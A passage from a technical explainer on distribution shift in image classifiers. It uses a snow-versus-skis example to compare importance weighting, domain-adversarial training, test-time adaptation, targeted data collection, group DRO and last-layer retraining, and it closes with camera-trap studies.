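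A smaller representation also makes the weights easier to estimate. For log weights with smoothness β and inputs of dimension p, the paper's upper bound on the error from estimating weights falls roughly as m^(−β/(2β+p)), where m is the number of images used for the domain classifier. For a representation of dimension d, d replaces p. If β = 2, halving the bound takes about 4,096 times as many images when p = 20, but only about 8 times as many when d = 2. This comparison assumes that the representation is sufficient and that the weights are equally smooth in both spaces.

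The paper compared four methods on six datasets, averaging ten runs. The table gives accuracy on the target.

| Dataset | Learned features, weights from features | Learned features, weights from original inputs | Learned features, no weights | Original inputs, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (simulated) | 97.0% | 96.4% | 95.2% | 95.7% |
| Moon (simulated) | 91.1% | 81.6% | 84.8% | 71.7% |
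| Blood | 74.4% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 50.6% |
| Breast cancer | 92.2% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 89.1% |
| Haberman | 70.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Office-Caltech (photographs) | 68.9% | 67.2% | 66.7% | 37.0% |

Weights computed from the learned features gave the highest accuracy every time, but on the photographs they were only 2.3 points more accurate than unweighted training. The experiments also used flattened weights, while the theory is about full weights.

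The photograph result is for networks trained from scratch. The paper also compared its method with other ways of adapting a network pre-trained on ImageNet to a new collection of photographs. The method was less accurate than ordinary unweighted training on three of the four target collections (85.9% against 95.8%, 76.9% against 87.5%, and 83.4% against 100%) and more accurate on the fourth (100% against 91.5%). The paper doesn't establish the cause of the lower accuracy on those three. Since image classifiers are often built from pre-trained networks, these results are a reason to compare the method with unweighted training before using it.

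The gains also depend on what information the representation keeps. If it records only whether there is snow, the weights are 0.90/0.42 = 2.1 for snow and 0.10/0.58 = 0.17 for bare ground, and the effective sample size is a reasonable 514. But the covariate shift assumption does not hold for the snow cue alone, so the weighted autumn photographs would still favour the snow rule, with an estimated accuracy of 91%.

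The paper's general error bound has separate terms for this failure. One is proportional to the average difference between the source and target probabilities of the label given the features. That difference is 0.42 here and 0 for a representation that keeps the skis. Another term covers the accuracy lost because the features omit relevant information. Even the best midwinter classifier that uses only snow would label everything "walking" and be right 57.2% of the time. Adding autumn images reduces neither term if the representation still omits the skis. Training on autumn labels alone may produce this representation, because snow predicts skiing well in autumn.

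## Adapting the classifier with unlabelled images

Importance weights change how much each autumn photograph counts in training, but a large network may fit all its training images and end up much the same with or without the weights. Unlabelled midwinter photographs can also be used to change the network itself. Some methods use them during training to make the network favour features that are equally common in both seasons. Others adjust a trained network while it is in use. None of these methods needs midwinter labels, so each relies on an assumption about which features will still predict the label.

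### A bound on the target error

Aligning the features of two seasons has its justification in a theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed in work published between 2006 and 2010. For every classifier h in a given class,

R_target(h) ≤ R_source(h) + d + J.

Two classifiers may disagree at different rates on the source and on the target. The distance d is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of classifiers in the class. The joint error J is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in the class can reach. With finite samples there is a further term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

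To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches J. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most d more often on the target than on the source, and on the source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

If the class contains only the snow rule and the skis rule, they disagree on 5% of autumn photographs and 52% of midwinter ones, so d is 0.47. The skis rule gives J = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. The bound on the midwinter error barely separates the bad classifier from the good one. It is 0.665 for the snow rule, whose true error is 0.518, and 0.62 for the skis rule, whose true error is 0.05.

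The bound is more useful if the representation keeps only the skis. Their share changes by one percentage point, so the distance d falls to 0.01 and the bound to 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.16. This suggests looking for a representation in which both the source error and d are small. We can estimate those two terms from labelled source images and unlabelled target images, but not J. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that J can make adaptation fail even when the distance is zero.

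### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a training method. Their network has three parts. A feature extractor computes the representation, a label predictor assigns a label from it, and a domain classifier works from the same features. The feature extractor and label predictor minimise

label loss on source − λ × (domain loss on source + domain loss on target),

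while the domain classifier minimises its own loss. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images, half from the source with labels and half from the target without.
2. Compute the features of all the images, the label loss on the source half, and the domain loss on both halves.
3. Adjust the label predictor to reduce the label loss, and the domain classifier to reduce the domain loss.
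4. Adjust the feature extractor to reduce the label loss and increase the domain loss.

The fourth step needs only one unusual component, a gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier. This layer passes the features on unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation. After training, the user discards the domain classifier.

Early in training the domain classifier is poor and its gradients are mostly noise, so Ganin and colleagues raised λ gradually from 0 towards 1. With p as the fraction of training completed, they used

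λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1,

which reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by the halfway point.

### When alignment favours the skis

In the skiing example, the share of photographs with snow rises from 42% to 90%, while the share with skis falls from 43% to 42%. The table gives the losses in bits for three representations, each with the best possible label predictor and domain classifier, for λ = 1. A domain classifier that can only guess has a total loss of 2 bits.

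| Features kept | Label loss in autumn | Domain loss, both seasons | Label loss minus domain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.45 | 1.60 | −1.15 |
| Skis | 0.29 | 2.00 | −1.71 |
| Snow and skis | 0.29 | 1.32 | −1.03 |

Without the domain loss, keeping only the skis is no better than keeping both features, and only 0.17 bits better than keeping only the snow. With the domain loss, keeping only the skis is clearly best. Alignment therefore favours discarding the snow, whereas training on the autumn labels alone does not.

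The evidence from real data is mixed. Ganin and colleagues trained small networks on reviews of one type of product and tested them on reviews of another. Across twelve pairs of product types, accuracy averaged 76.3% with adversarial training and 76.1% without it. When the networks used features from a separate denoising method, the averages were 81.3% and 80.3%. Adversarial training reduced the measured distance between the domains, as intended, but the denoising features improved accuracy more, even though they made the domains easier to tell apart. A small distance is therefore not necessary for good transfer or a reliable sign of it.

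### When alignment must fail

Suppose that the lifts stay closed one winter and nobody brings skis. Under the example's labelling rule, 5% of photographs without visible skis still show skiing, so the share of skiing photographs falls from 44% to 5%. If a representation is perfectly aligned, any classifier that uses it must answer "skiing" equally often in both seasons. Call this share q. The error in a season is at least the gap between q and the true share of skiing, so

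autumn error + winter error ≥ |q − 0.44| + |q − 0.05| ≥ 0.39.

A classifier with 5% error in autumn would have at least 34% error in that winter. The ordinary skis rule, which is not aligned, has 5% error in both seasons.

The idea comes from Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Their theorem, which uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, also covers imperfect alignment but gives a weaker limit here, about 0.08. They conclude that adaptation should account for the change in label proportions. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that only align features and minimise source error "fundamentally flawed" when the label proportions differ.

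Alignment can even favour the shortcut. If 42% of photographs show snow in the winter without lifts, the same share as in autumn, then snow is a perfectly aligned feature. The share with skis has dropped from 43% to zero, so the domain loss penalises using skis as a feature. The snow rule would have an error of 43% that winter, and its errors for the two seasons would sum to 0.52.

Equal label proportions don't guarantee success either. In a counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. The rule "1 between −½ and 1½" is right everywhere. If the representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, but the labels are reversed. Every classifier is then wrong at each point in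 exactly one of the domains, so its error rates in the two domains sum to 1. The representation has reduced the distance to zero while raising J from 0 to 1.

*KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that J is zero if both domains share a labelling function that belongs to the model class. In the counterexample, the domains share such a function on the inputs but not on the representation. Johansson and colleagues add that adaptation can fail even if some aligned representation supports an accurate classifier.

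Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks on three collections of digits with different label proportions. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly, peaked within ten iterations, and then gradually declined while source accuracy kept rising. The decline fits the theory, though it could have other causes. It is also a practical problem, because the user can't see the peak without target labels.

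### Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics

A network in use can adapt without the training images. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean μ from each internal feature and divide by a standard deviation σ. Normally both numbers come from the training images. The simplest adaptation replaces them with values computed from a batch of new images and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

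The skiing example shows how this can help. Suppose snow and skis are internal features with value +1 when present and −1 when absent. A model normalises both, adds them and answers "skiing" if the sum is positive. With autumn statistics, a photograph of snow without skis scores 1.18 − 0.87 = 0.31, so the model answers "skiing", which is usually wrong. In midwinter the snow feature has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60, so with midwinter statistics snow contributes only (1 − 0.80)/0.60 = 0.33. The same photograph then scores 0.33 − 0.85 = −0.52, and the model answers "walking". Midwinter accuracy rises from 50% to 93%. A model that uses only snow gains nothing, because 0.33 is still positive.

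Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested the method on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. New statistics raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, from 39.2% to 50.7%. For weather effects such as artificial snow, frost and fog, the error fell from 53.9% to 43.8%. These effects change how a picture looks but not its scenery, so the results are better evidence of how the method handles photographs taken in a snowstorm than of whether it corrects a classifier that mistakes white ground for skiing.

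When the new batch is small, its statistics are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues mix them with the old ones:

μ = [N / (N + n)] μ_source + [n / (N + n)] μ_target,

and similarly for the variance. Here n is the number of new images, and N sets how much the old statistics count. With n = 8 and N = 16, the new batch supplies a third of the mean. They recommend an N between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images.

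The method assumes that the images in a batch have changed in the same way. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions together, adaptation barely reduced the error, from 61.1% to 60.9%. A network with group normalisation, which calculates its statistics separately for each image, had an error of 57.3% without any adaptation.

Large-scale pre-training also removed the benefit. For one network trained only on ImageNet, adaptation lowered a relative error score from 66.6 to 56.7. After pre-training on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the score was 51.7 before adaptation and 51.6 after. Adaptation made a larger version worse, raising its score from 45.7 to 47.3. These older results are a reason not to expect large gains from the method on today's heavily pre-trained models, many of which have no batch-normalisation layers to adapt.

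### Minimising the entropy of the predictions

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go one step further and train the network on its own predictions. The entropy of a prediction,

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c,

is zero when the network puts all the probability on one label and highest when it spreads it evenly. On corrupted images, the researchers found, predictions with lower entropy were more often right, so they used low entropy as a substitute for labels. For each batch, their method

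1. recomputes the normalisation statistics and predicts the labels;
2. calculates how the average entropy depends on the scale and shift that each normalisation layer applies after normalising;
3. changes those scales and shifts slightly to lower the entropy, which affects the next batch.

Adaptation changes only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Changing so few parameters limits how far the network can move from its original training.

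The table gives error rates from their comparison. The first two columns are for small images with the strongest corruptions, and the third is for a network trained on photographed house numbers and tested on handwritten digits.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | House numbers to handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% | 18.2% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 18.3% | 38.9% | 15.0% |
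| New batch statistics | 17.3% | 42.6% | 15.7% |
| Tent, one pass | 14.3% | 37.3% | 10.0% |

On ImageNet-C, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for new statistics alone. But in the reverse transfer, from handwriting to house numbers, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Tent makes the classifier's predictions more confident, which doesn't help when most of them are wrong to begin with.

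### Growing confidence in the wrong cue

The entropy objective doesn't measure whether predictions are right. For example, the model that uses only snow answers "skiing" with 90.7% confidence whenever the ground is white, but in midwinter it is right on 45% of those photographs. If adaptation raises its confidence on them to 99%, the average entropy falls from 0.31 to 0.06 (in natural-log units), so the objective improves. However, the accuracy stays the same and the log loss rises from 1.35 to 2.54.

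A model that uses both cues is also at risk. Its predictions for photographs of snow without skis have high entropy because the cues conflict, and the quickest way to lower the entropy is to make the model more confident in the class it already favours. If that class is "skiing", adaptation strengthens the shortcut on half of all midwinter photographs. This is inferred from the objective and has not been shown by experiment, but it means that results on blurred or noisy pictures may not carry over to pictures with misleading scenery.

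### Small batches and batches dominated by one class

Schneider and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 using a single new image. When they weighted the image's statistics and the old ones equally (N = 1), the network's relative error rose from 76.7 without adaptation to 118. When they gave the old statistics 16 times as much weight as the new ones (N = 16), the error fell to 71.4. If they ignored the old statistics completely, they needed about eight images to match the unadapted network.

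A batch with an unusual mix of labels causes a different problem, because normalisation shrinks the contribution of any feature that has become common, including those the classifier should recognise. If skis appear in 90% of the photographs from a race day, while snow is as common as in autumn, normalisation shrinks the contribution of visible skis from 1.15 to 0.33, just as it shrank that of snow in midwinter. A skier on bare ground then scores −0.85 + 0.33 = −0.52, and the model wrongly classifies the photograph as "walking".

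Schneider and colleagues advise shuffling the test images so that each batch contains a representative mix. A live camera can't do this, but it can keep a running average over many batches. They found that this works about as well as using the full set, even when images are processed one at a time.

*Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) tested adaptation on data that change naturally over time, including yearbook portraits and satellite images. On the satellite images, methods that rely on batch statistics were nearly reduced to random guessing at the smallest batch sizes. When label proportions also varied, several methods, including Tent, ran out of memory at large batch sizes before they matched the unadapted model's performance. The paper's own method, which does not depend on batch statistics, remained stable with batches of 1 to 2,048 images.

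### Collapse to a single label

A classifier can trivially minimise entropy by giving every image the same label with full confidence. Wang and colleagues relied on shared parameters to prevent this, since any change to them has to suit every image in the batch. This protection weakens when most images get the same label.

Suppose adaptation can only add a constant to the snow-only model's log odds for "skiing". Adding 1 raises the model's confidence on photographs of snow and lowers it on photographs of bare ground. In autumn, when 42% of photographs show snow, this raises the average entropy from 0.31 to 0.38, so the method would not make this change. In midwinter, when 90% show snow, it lowers the average entropy from 0.31 to 0.19. Adding 5 lowers it to 0.03, by which point the model labels every photograph "skiing".

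*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines such collapses in larger networks and identifies three conditions that make adaptation unstable: mixed types of shift, small batches and label proportions that vary over time. Adaptation was more stable in networks with group or layer normalisation, which don't depend on the batch, but these networks could still collapse, especially under severe shifts. Just before a collapse, the gradients often exploded and then faded, which suggests that a few noisy images had disrupted the model. The internal features also became highly correlated and biased towards one class.

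Their method therefore skips images with high entropy and looks for parameter settings where small disturbances have little effect on the entropy. An extended version also penalises correlation and bias in the features. They report that the extension improved accuracy by 21.9% over the basic version for one network that adapted continuously while label proportions changed. *STAG* (2024) also reports that stabilising the updates helps on streams where a few classes dominate for a while, with average gains of up to 7.33% for Tent.

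Models that learn from images and text also have this problem. *Mint* (2025), which adapts such models to corrupted images, describes entropy minimisation as often unstable. According to *CAMA* (2026), corruption already moves CLIP's features closer together, and entropy minimisation moves them closer still until, in one illustration, the model predicts "cat" for everything. *CAMA* adds a term that discourages identical predictions, and reports better results than earlier methods in all but one combination of model and benchmark. Such a term suits test sets with many balanced classes, but in the winter without lifts, nearly identical predictions would be correct.

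### Drift over long runs

Each entropy update starts from the parameters that the previous update produced, so mistakes can accumulate. New batch statistics don't accumulate mistakes if the network recomputes them from scratch each time. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) shows this with a stream of corrupted images in which the same noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. With new statistics alone, accuracy on that noise was 72.46% both times.

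The study ran three methods, including Tent, for 256 batches without a reset, and none collapsed. This is only partly reassuring, because a camera that fills one batch an hour would get through 256 batches in eleven days, and a winter lasts much longer. Tent also sometimes did harm when the original predictions were already good, because sharpening them could bring little improvement and could overshoot.

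Niu and colleagues mention two safeguards from other work: resetting the parameters periodically, and monitoring predictive performance to raise an alert if the model is about to collapse. A reset is easy if the user keeps a copy of the original network. It also stops a model that has adapted to months of snow from carrying those changes into spring.

### Choosing settings without target labels

All these methods have settings, such as λ, N, the learning rate and the time between resets, which are usually chosen by measuring the classifier's accuracy on labelled images like those it will be used on. Without such labels, importance-weighted cross-validation can be used instead, if the weights are good. Ganin and colleagues used another method, called reverse validation. They trained a classifier with the candidate settings, used it to label the target images, and trained a second classifier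 in the opposite direction, from the newly labelled target images to the source images. They scored the settings by the second classifier's error on held-out source images, whose true labels are known.

In the skiing example, reverse validation picks the right rule by a small margin. If the first classifier uses snow, the second can learn the snow rule from its labels and score 90.5% in autumn, compared with 95% if the first uses skis. These scores don't show that the snow rule is right on only 48% of midwinter photographs. In the winter without lifts, reverse validation picks the wrong rule. The skis rule labels every photograph "walking", so the second classifier learns to always answer "walking" and scores 56% in autumn. The snow rule still leads to a score of 90.5%, although it is right on 57% of that winter's photographs, compared with 95% for the skis rule.

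Label-free estimates of accuracy have similar weaknesses. Schneider and colleagues predicted a network's error from the distance between its old and new statistics, after fitting the relationship on other corruptions. For weather effects, they predicted an average error of 42.9%, but the true error was 53.9%. That gap is as large as the gain from adaptation. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes an estimate based on how much predictions disagree under dropout. Like agreement between separate models, it fails if every part of the network relies on snow.

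A sounder approach is to choose the settings on a different shift for which labels exist. Schneider and colleagues did this when they selected N on four corruptions that they kept out of the final test. For seasonal photographs, the shift could be last year's change from autumn to winter or the same change at another site. The user then fixes the settings before the new season starts, and compares the adapted network with the original on a few labelled photographs from that season. About 20 would usually be enough to distinguish 93% accuracy from 50%.

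## Collecting, altering and labelling training images

Unlabelled midwinter photographs can show that snow without skis has become common, but only labels can establish that such photographs usually show walking. The most direct remedy is therefore to collect and label photographs of snow without skis, which the autumn set lacks.

Suppose we add 200 photographs of snow without skis to the original 1,000, which contain about 20. Under the labelling rule, about 190 of the new photographs show walking and 10 show skiing. The accuracies on the enlarged training set are

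snow rule: (905 + 10) / 1,200 = 76%,

skis rule: (950 + 190) / 1,200 = 95%.

The skis rule's lead grows from 4.5 points to almost 19. In the small model that added up a snow signal and a ski signal, the snow signal must now be at least 31% stronger than the ski signal to dominate after one training step, up from 5%. The importance weight of snow without skis falls from 25 to 2.7, and the effective sample size for midwinter rises from 77 to about 640.

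New photographs also add variety, which weighting the same 20 pictures can't do, and they would help even if the autumn set had contained no pictures of snow without skis.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on versions of the Waterbirds dataset that varied in how many birds appeared on an unusual background. Its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately was 38.4% when every training bird had its usual background, 73.8% when 5% had the other background, and 91.9% when half did.

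We have to choose the photographs by what they show, before anyone labels them. If we collected only pictures already known to show walkers, about 1 in 220 training photographs of snow without skis would show skiing, instead of 1 in 20, so the training set would follow a different labelling rule from the real one.

### Choosing which photographs to label

The table compares three ways of spending 200 labels.

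| 200 added photographs | Snow rule's training accuracy | Effective sample size for midwinter |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from autumn | 90.5% | 93 |
| Random, from midwinter | 83% | 410 |
| Snow without skis | 76% | 640 |

We should label the photographs with the largest importance weights first, because they raise the effective sample size most, and recompute the weights as the set grows. In the example, photographs of snow without skis remain the best choice until we have 500 of them, though each label adds less than the one before. The first 100 raise the effective sample size from 77 to about 400, and the next 100 raise it to 640.

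With real photographs, a domain classifier can produce the ranking. It may rank images highly just because they are dark or were taken with a new lens, so it is safer to group the top images by similarity and label some from each group. Another option is to label the photographs on which two models disagree, but this is useful only if the models have learned different cues. In midwinter, nearly all the photographs on which the snow rule and the skis rule disagree show snow without skis.

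A common alternative, uncertainty sampling, picks the photographs the classifier is least confident about. The snow-only model is slightly less confident on bare ground than on snow, so this method would pick photographs of bare ground, where we need labels least.

A set chosen in any of these ways can't be used directly to measure accuracy. For example, the snow rule is wrong on 95% of the 200 added photographs but on 52% of midwinter photographs overall. Measuring the error or running an alarm still requires a separate random sample.

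### Changing the background

Before the first snowfall, there may be no new images with snow to collect. If we know the background is the shortcut, we can cut the people out of autumn photographs and paste them onto pictures of snowy ground from an earlier winter or another site. If we paste every person onto snow and bare ground equally often, the snow rule is right on only 50% of the resulting images, while the skis rule is still right on 95%.

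This depends on the cut-outs keeping the skis, which are thin and easy to lose. If cutting removed the skis from a third of the people who had visible ones, the share of skiing among pictures without skis would rise from 5% to 23%. We also have to paste both skiers and walkers. If only walkers had pasted snow behind them, a network could learn to associate pasted snow with walking and real snow with skiing.

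Painting snow onto the ground in autumn photographs carries the same risk. Neither painting nor pasting changes people's clothes, so a walker photographed in autumn may still be wearing a light jacket rather than what people wear in January. Filters that add falling snow are even less suitable, because they leave the scenery unchanged.

### Adapting a camera trap on the device

*In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models in IoT-Enabled Camera Traps for Efficient Adaptation* (Rastikerdar and Guan, 2024) describes WildFiT, a system built around background swapping. WildFiT runs on a small computer inside the camera and retrains the classifier there.

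They first measured the problem at three sites in the Serengeti. They trained a small network on images from 154 other sites and from the start of each of the three sites' records, then compared its accuracy on the rest of the first third of each record with that on the last third. Accuracy fell from 80.6% to 52.1% at one site, from 67.9% to 59.2% at another and from 87.9% to 63.8% at the third. The camera had also moved at the site with the smallest fall. At the other two, the visible change was seasonal.

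WildFiT stores cut-outs of animals from the original training images and pastes them onto recent pictures of the empty scene. It puts each animal near its original position in the frame, adds several animals for species that live in herds, and matches the time of day. These rules raised accuracy from 82.9% with random placement to 86.9%.

In a test on 27 sites, average accuracy was 70.0% without retraining and 90.5% after retraining with the pasted images. Two generic ways of mixing images reached 81.4% and 82.8%, and two image generators reached 86.1% and 87.4%. The researchers attribute the generators' lower scores to visual artefacts and altered animals. The gains were very uneven. One site rose from 3.8% to 98.5%, and without it the average gain would be 17.6 points instead of 20.5. The sites were new to the network, so the gain reflects adaptation to a new place as well as to changes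 over time. Part of the gain may come simply from training on images of the empty site, since "empty" was one of the classes.

To decide when to retrain, WildFiT compares each new background with an earlier one from about the same hour and checks for changes in the mix of predicted species. If either changes, it tests the classifier on freshly pasted images and retrains only if accuracy has fallen. The table gives the average accuracy of the whole system and some alternatives on three collections.

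| Method | Serengeti, season 1 | Serengeti, season 4 | Enonkishu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images, labelled by the network itself | 55.4% | 58.3% | 39.3% |
| Real images with true labels | 66.0% | 71.3% | 53.1% |
| Pasted images, retrained once | 79.8% | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| Pasted images, retrained when backgrounds change | 91.1% | 87.1% | 75.8% |
| Full system | 91.6% | 88.9% | 76.2% |

Pasted images did better than real ones with true labels. But the real images were limited to those that happened to arrive, and many species were missing or rare, while WildFiT could paste as many of each species as it needed. The comparison shows that balance matters, but it doesn't test deliberately collecting real images of the missing combinations.

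In a replay of 37 days of images from one site, the system checked the classifier nearly 1,000 times and retrained it seven times, using only 11.2 watt-hours, which the researchers equate to three AA batteries. The system's main assumption is that backgrounds change more than animals do. If a species grew a white winter coat, the stored cut-outs would show the wrong coat in both the training and test images, so the system's own check would miss the problem.

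### Training for the worst group

If the old photographs already include a few of each combination, we can change the training objective instead of the images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training images into groups, usually one for each pairing of label and shortcut, and minimise the loss of the worst group:

min over θ of max over g of E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

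Here θ is the model's parameters and E_g is the average over group g. The method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, and it keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step it takes an image from some group, multiplies that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the model in proportion to q_g, so groups with high losses get more influence. The model's average loss on any mixture of the groups is no higher than its loss on the worst group, so the user doesn't need to know the proportions in the coming winter.

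On its own, group DRO barely helped networks that fit every training image, because their loss was close to zero in every group. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. Group DRO worked once Sagawa and colleagues used a much stronger L2 penalty or stopped training early. The table gives the results on Waterbirds after they had tuned each method.

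| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Sampling all groups equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Most of the improvement came from equal sampling, which is simpler than group DRO. But on a task about pairs of sentences, equal sampling scored 64.8% in the worst group, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

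Group DRO requires a group label for every training image, but not for the images the model classifies in use. In the skiing example, someone has to mark each autumn photograph as snowy or bare, which is easy once we suspect the snow. Exceptions to the labelling rule cause more trouble. If we group by label and ground, the snow rule is wrong on every walker on snow, but the skis rule is also wrong on 51% of them, about as often as a coin toss would be. This is because walkers on snow are so rare in autumn that those with skis in view, such as people carrying them, make up half the group. In midwinter they are only 4% of the walkers on snow, so midwinter isn't a mixture of the autumn groups and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

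Grouping the images by ground and visible skis solves both problems. Worst-group accuracy is then 5% for the snow rule and 95% for the skis rule. But the user must already know that skis are the right feature.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network can compute a useful feature and still give it little weight in its answer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test images with plain grey. A network trained with no birds on mismatched backgrounds had scored 38.4% in the worst group on the original images. It scored 94% on the grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The first network had therefore learned useful features of the birds, but relied on the background when there was one.

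Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the network as usual.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, and compute the features of a small, balanced set of labelled images that played no part in training.
3. Fit a new last layer to those features by logistic regression.

In the skiing example, 20 photographs of each of the four kinds would be enough to choose between the rules, because the snow rule is right on 50% of those 80 photographs and the skis rule is right on 95%. Fitting one layer takes minutes, even for a large network.

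The method fails if the features don't include the skis. The Waterbirds networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so their bird features may not have come from the biased data. Kirichenko and colleagues so also trained small networks from scratch on images with a simple handwritten digit in the top half, as the shortcut, and a harder picture in the bottom half. The harder feature could still be recovered with high accuracy when the two halves indicated different classes in 1% or 5% of training images, but not when they always matched and the harder half showed cars and trucks.

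Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. They fitted the new classifier to selected features from all the layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. In the WildFiT experiments, retraining only the last layer on pasted images gave 80.2%, against 89.5% for retraining the whole network.

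Other researchers had reported that retraining the last layer helps even when the retraining set is as unbalanced as the original one. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 1:20 to 1:1, separately for the first training and the retraining, and compared the results with ordinary networks given the same total amount of data. Retraining gave clear gains only when its images were better balanced than the original ones. The procedure is thus mainly a way to use balanced data with little computation, and 80 more randomly chosen autumn photographs would do little to correct the snow rule.

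Some versions of the method don't need group labels. One gives each image a weight proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the first network assigned to the correct label and γ is a setting, so the images that the network got wrong count most. Hill and colleagues attribute the method's success to indirectly balancing the groups. It would work less well in the skiing example, where the snow rule makes about 95 errors on 1,000 autumn photographs and the skis rule is right on only half of those. The other half are exceptions to the labelling rule, and giving them more weight would not help training.

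### StreamTrap: 546 camera traps over time

All these methods score higher when the test images resemble the images used for the repair. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition Over Time*, tested a harder and more realistic case. Their benchmark, StreamTrap, has 546 camera traps from 17 datasets, each with more than 1,000 images over at least six months. They divided each trap's record into intervals of about 30 days. At each interval, a model could learn from all labelled images up to that point, and they tested it on the next. They averaged accuracy across species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

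The starting model was BioCLIP 2, which was pre-trained on biological images and text and can recognise over 800,000 species. Without tuning, but given a list of the species at each site, it scored above 90% at 161 sites and between 50% and 80% at 162 others. The next table shows the average results for 20 sites chosen to cover the whole range.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without tuning | 75.8% |
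| Naive fine-tuning on all past data | 53.2% |
| Improved recipe on all past data | 82.2% |
| Improved recipe with training data from every interval, including later ones | 90.4% |

Naive fine-tuning made the model worse at all 20 sites, even though it used true labels from the same camera. Jeon and colleagues identify two causes, one of which is the imbalance between species. On average, the two most common species at a site supply about 4,500 images, or 71% of the total, while the two rarest supply about 49 images. Naive fine-tuning was still worse than no tuning at 214 of the 546 sites when the researchers used data from every interval, which removes most of the shift over time.

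The other cause is change between intervals. Vegetation, light and weather alter the backgrounds, and animals arrive and leave. To measure the change in species, Jeon and colleagues add up the absolute differences between each species' share in one interval and the next, then average these totals over the record. The measure is 0 if the proportions never change and 2 if neighbouring intervals have no species in common. The two cameras they illustrate have values of 0.12 and 0.77. Both the species proportions, P(Y), and the distribution of images within each species, P(X|Y), therefore change, so correcting for backgrounds alone can't be enough. The measure covers only species proportions, and Jeon and colleagues don't report how much of the loss comes from backgrounds.

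The improved recipe addresses the imbalance in two ways. Its loss function, balanced softmax, is

−log [n_y e^(s_y) / Σ_c n_c e^(s_c)],

where s_c is the model's score for species c and n_c the number of training images of that species. The counts account for common species during training, so the scores themselves don't need to favour them, and the model drops the counts when in use. The recipe also uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pre-trained weights and trains only small added matrices, so that the model keeps more of what it learned before. In a comparison that used data from all intervals, the loss alone gave 85.1% and LoRA alone 86.0%, against 85.9% for naive fine-tuning. Together they gave 90.3%.

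In the forward-looking test, the recipe still scored below the untuned model at five of the 20 sites, and at four of those the untuned model scored above 84%. At the six sites where the untuned model did worst, the recipe gained between 10 and 27 points.

A newer model isn't always better, since the coming month may resemble last winter more than last month. On 50 further sites, the recipe averaged 79.8%, while choosing the best earlier or current model for each interval would have given 86.1%. That choice used the test labels, so 86.1% is an upper limit. Jeon and colleagues also tried to predict from unlabelled images whether labelling and retraining on an interval would help. Rules based on confidence and on distance between features were right 47–48% of the time, no better than chance.

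### What larger pre-trained models change

A pre-trained model's training images may include walkers in snow, even if nobody has yet photographed them at a particular site. Pre-training can supply features and variety that a small local collection lacks, so testing the untuned model is the natural first step. At the 161 StreamTrap sites above 90%, the model may not need tuning.

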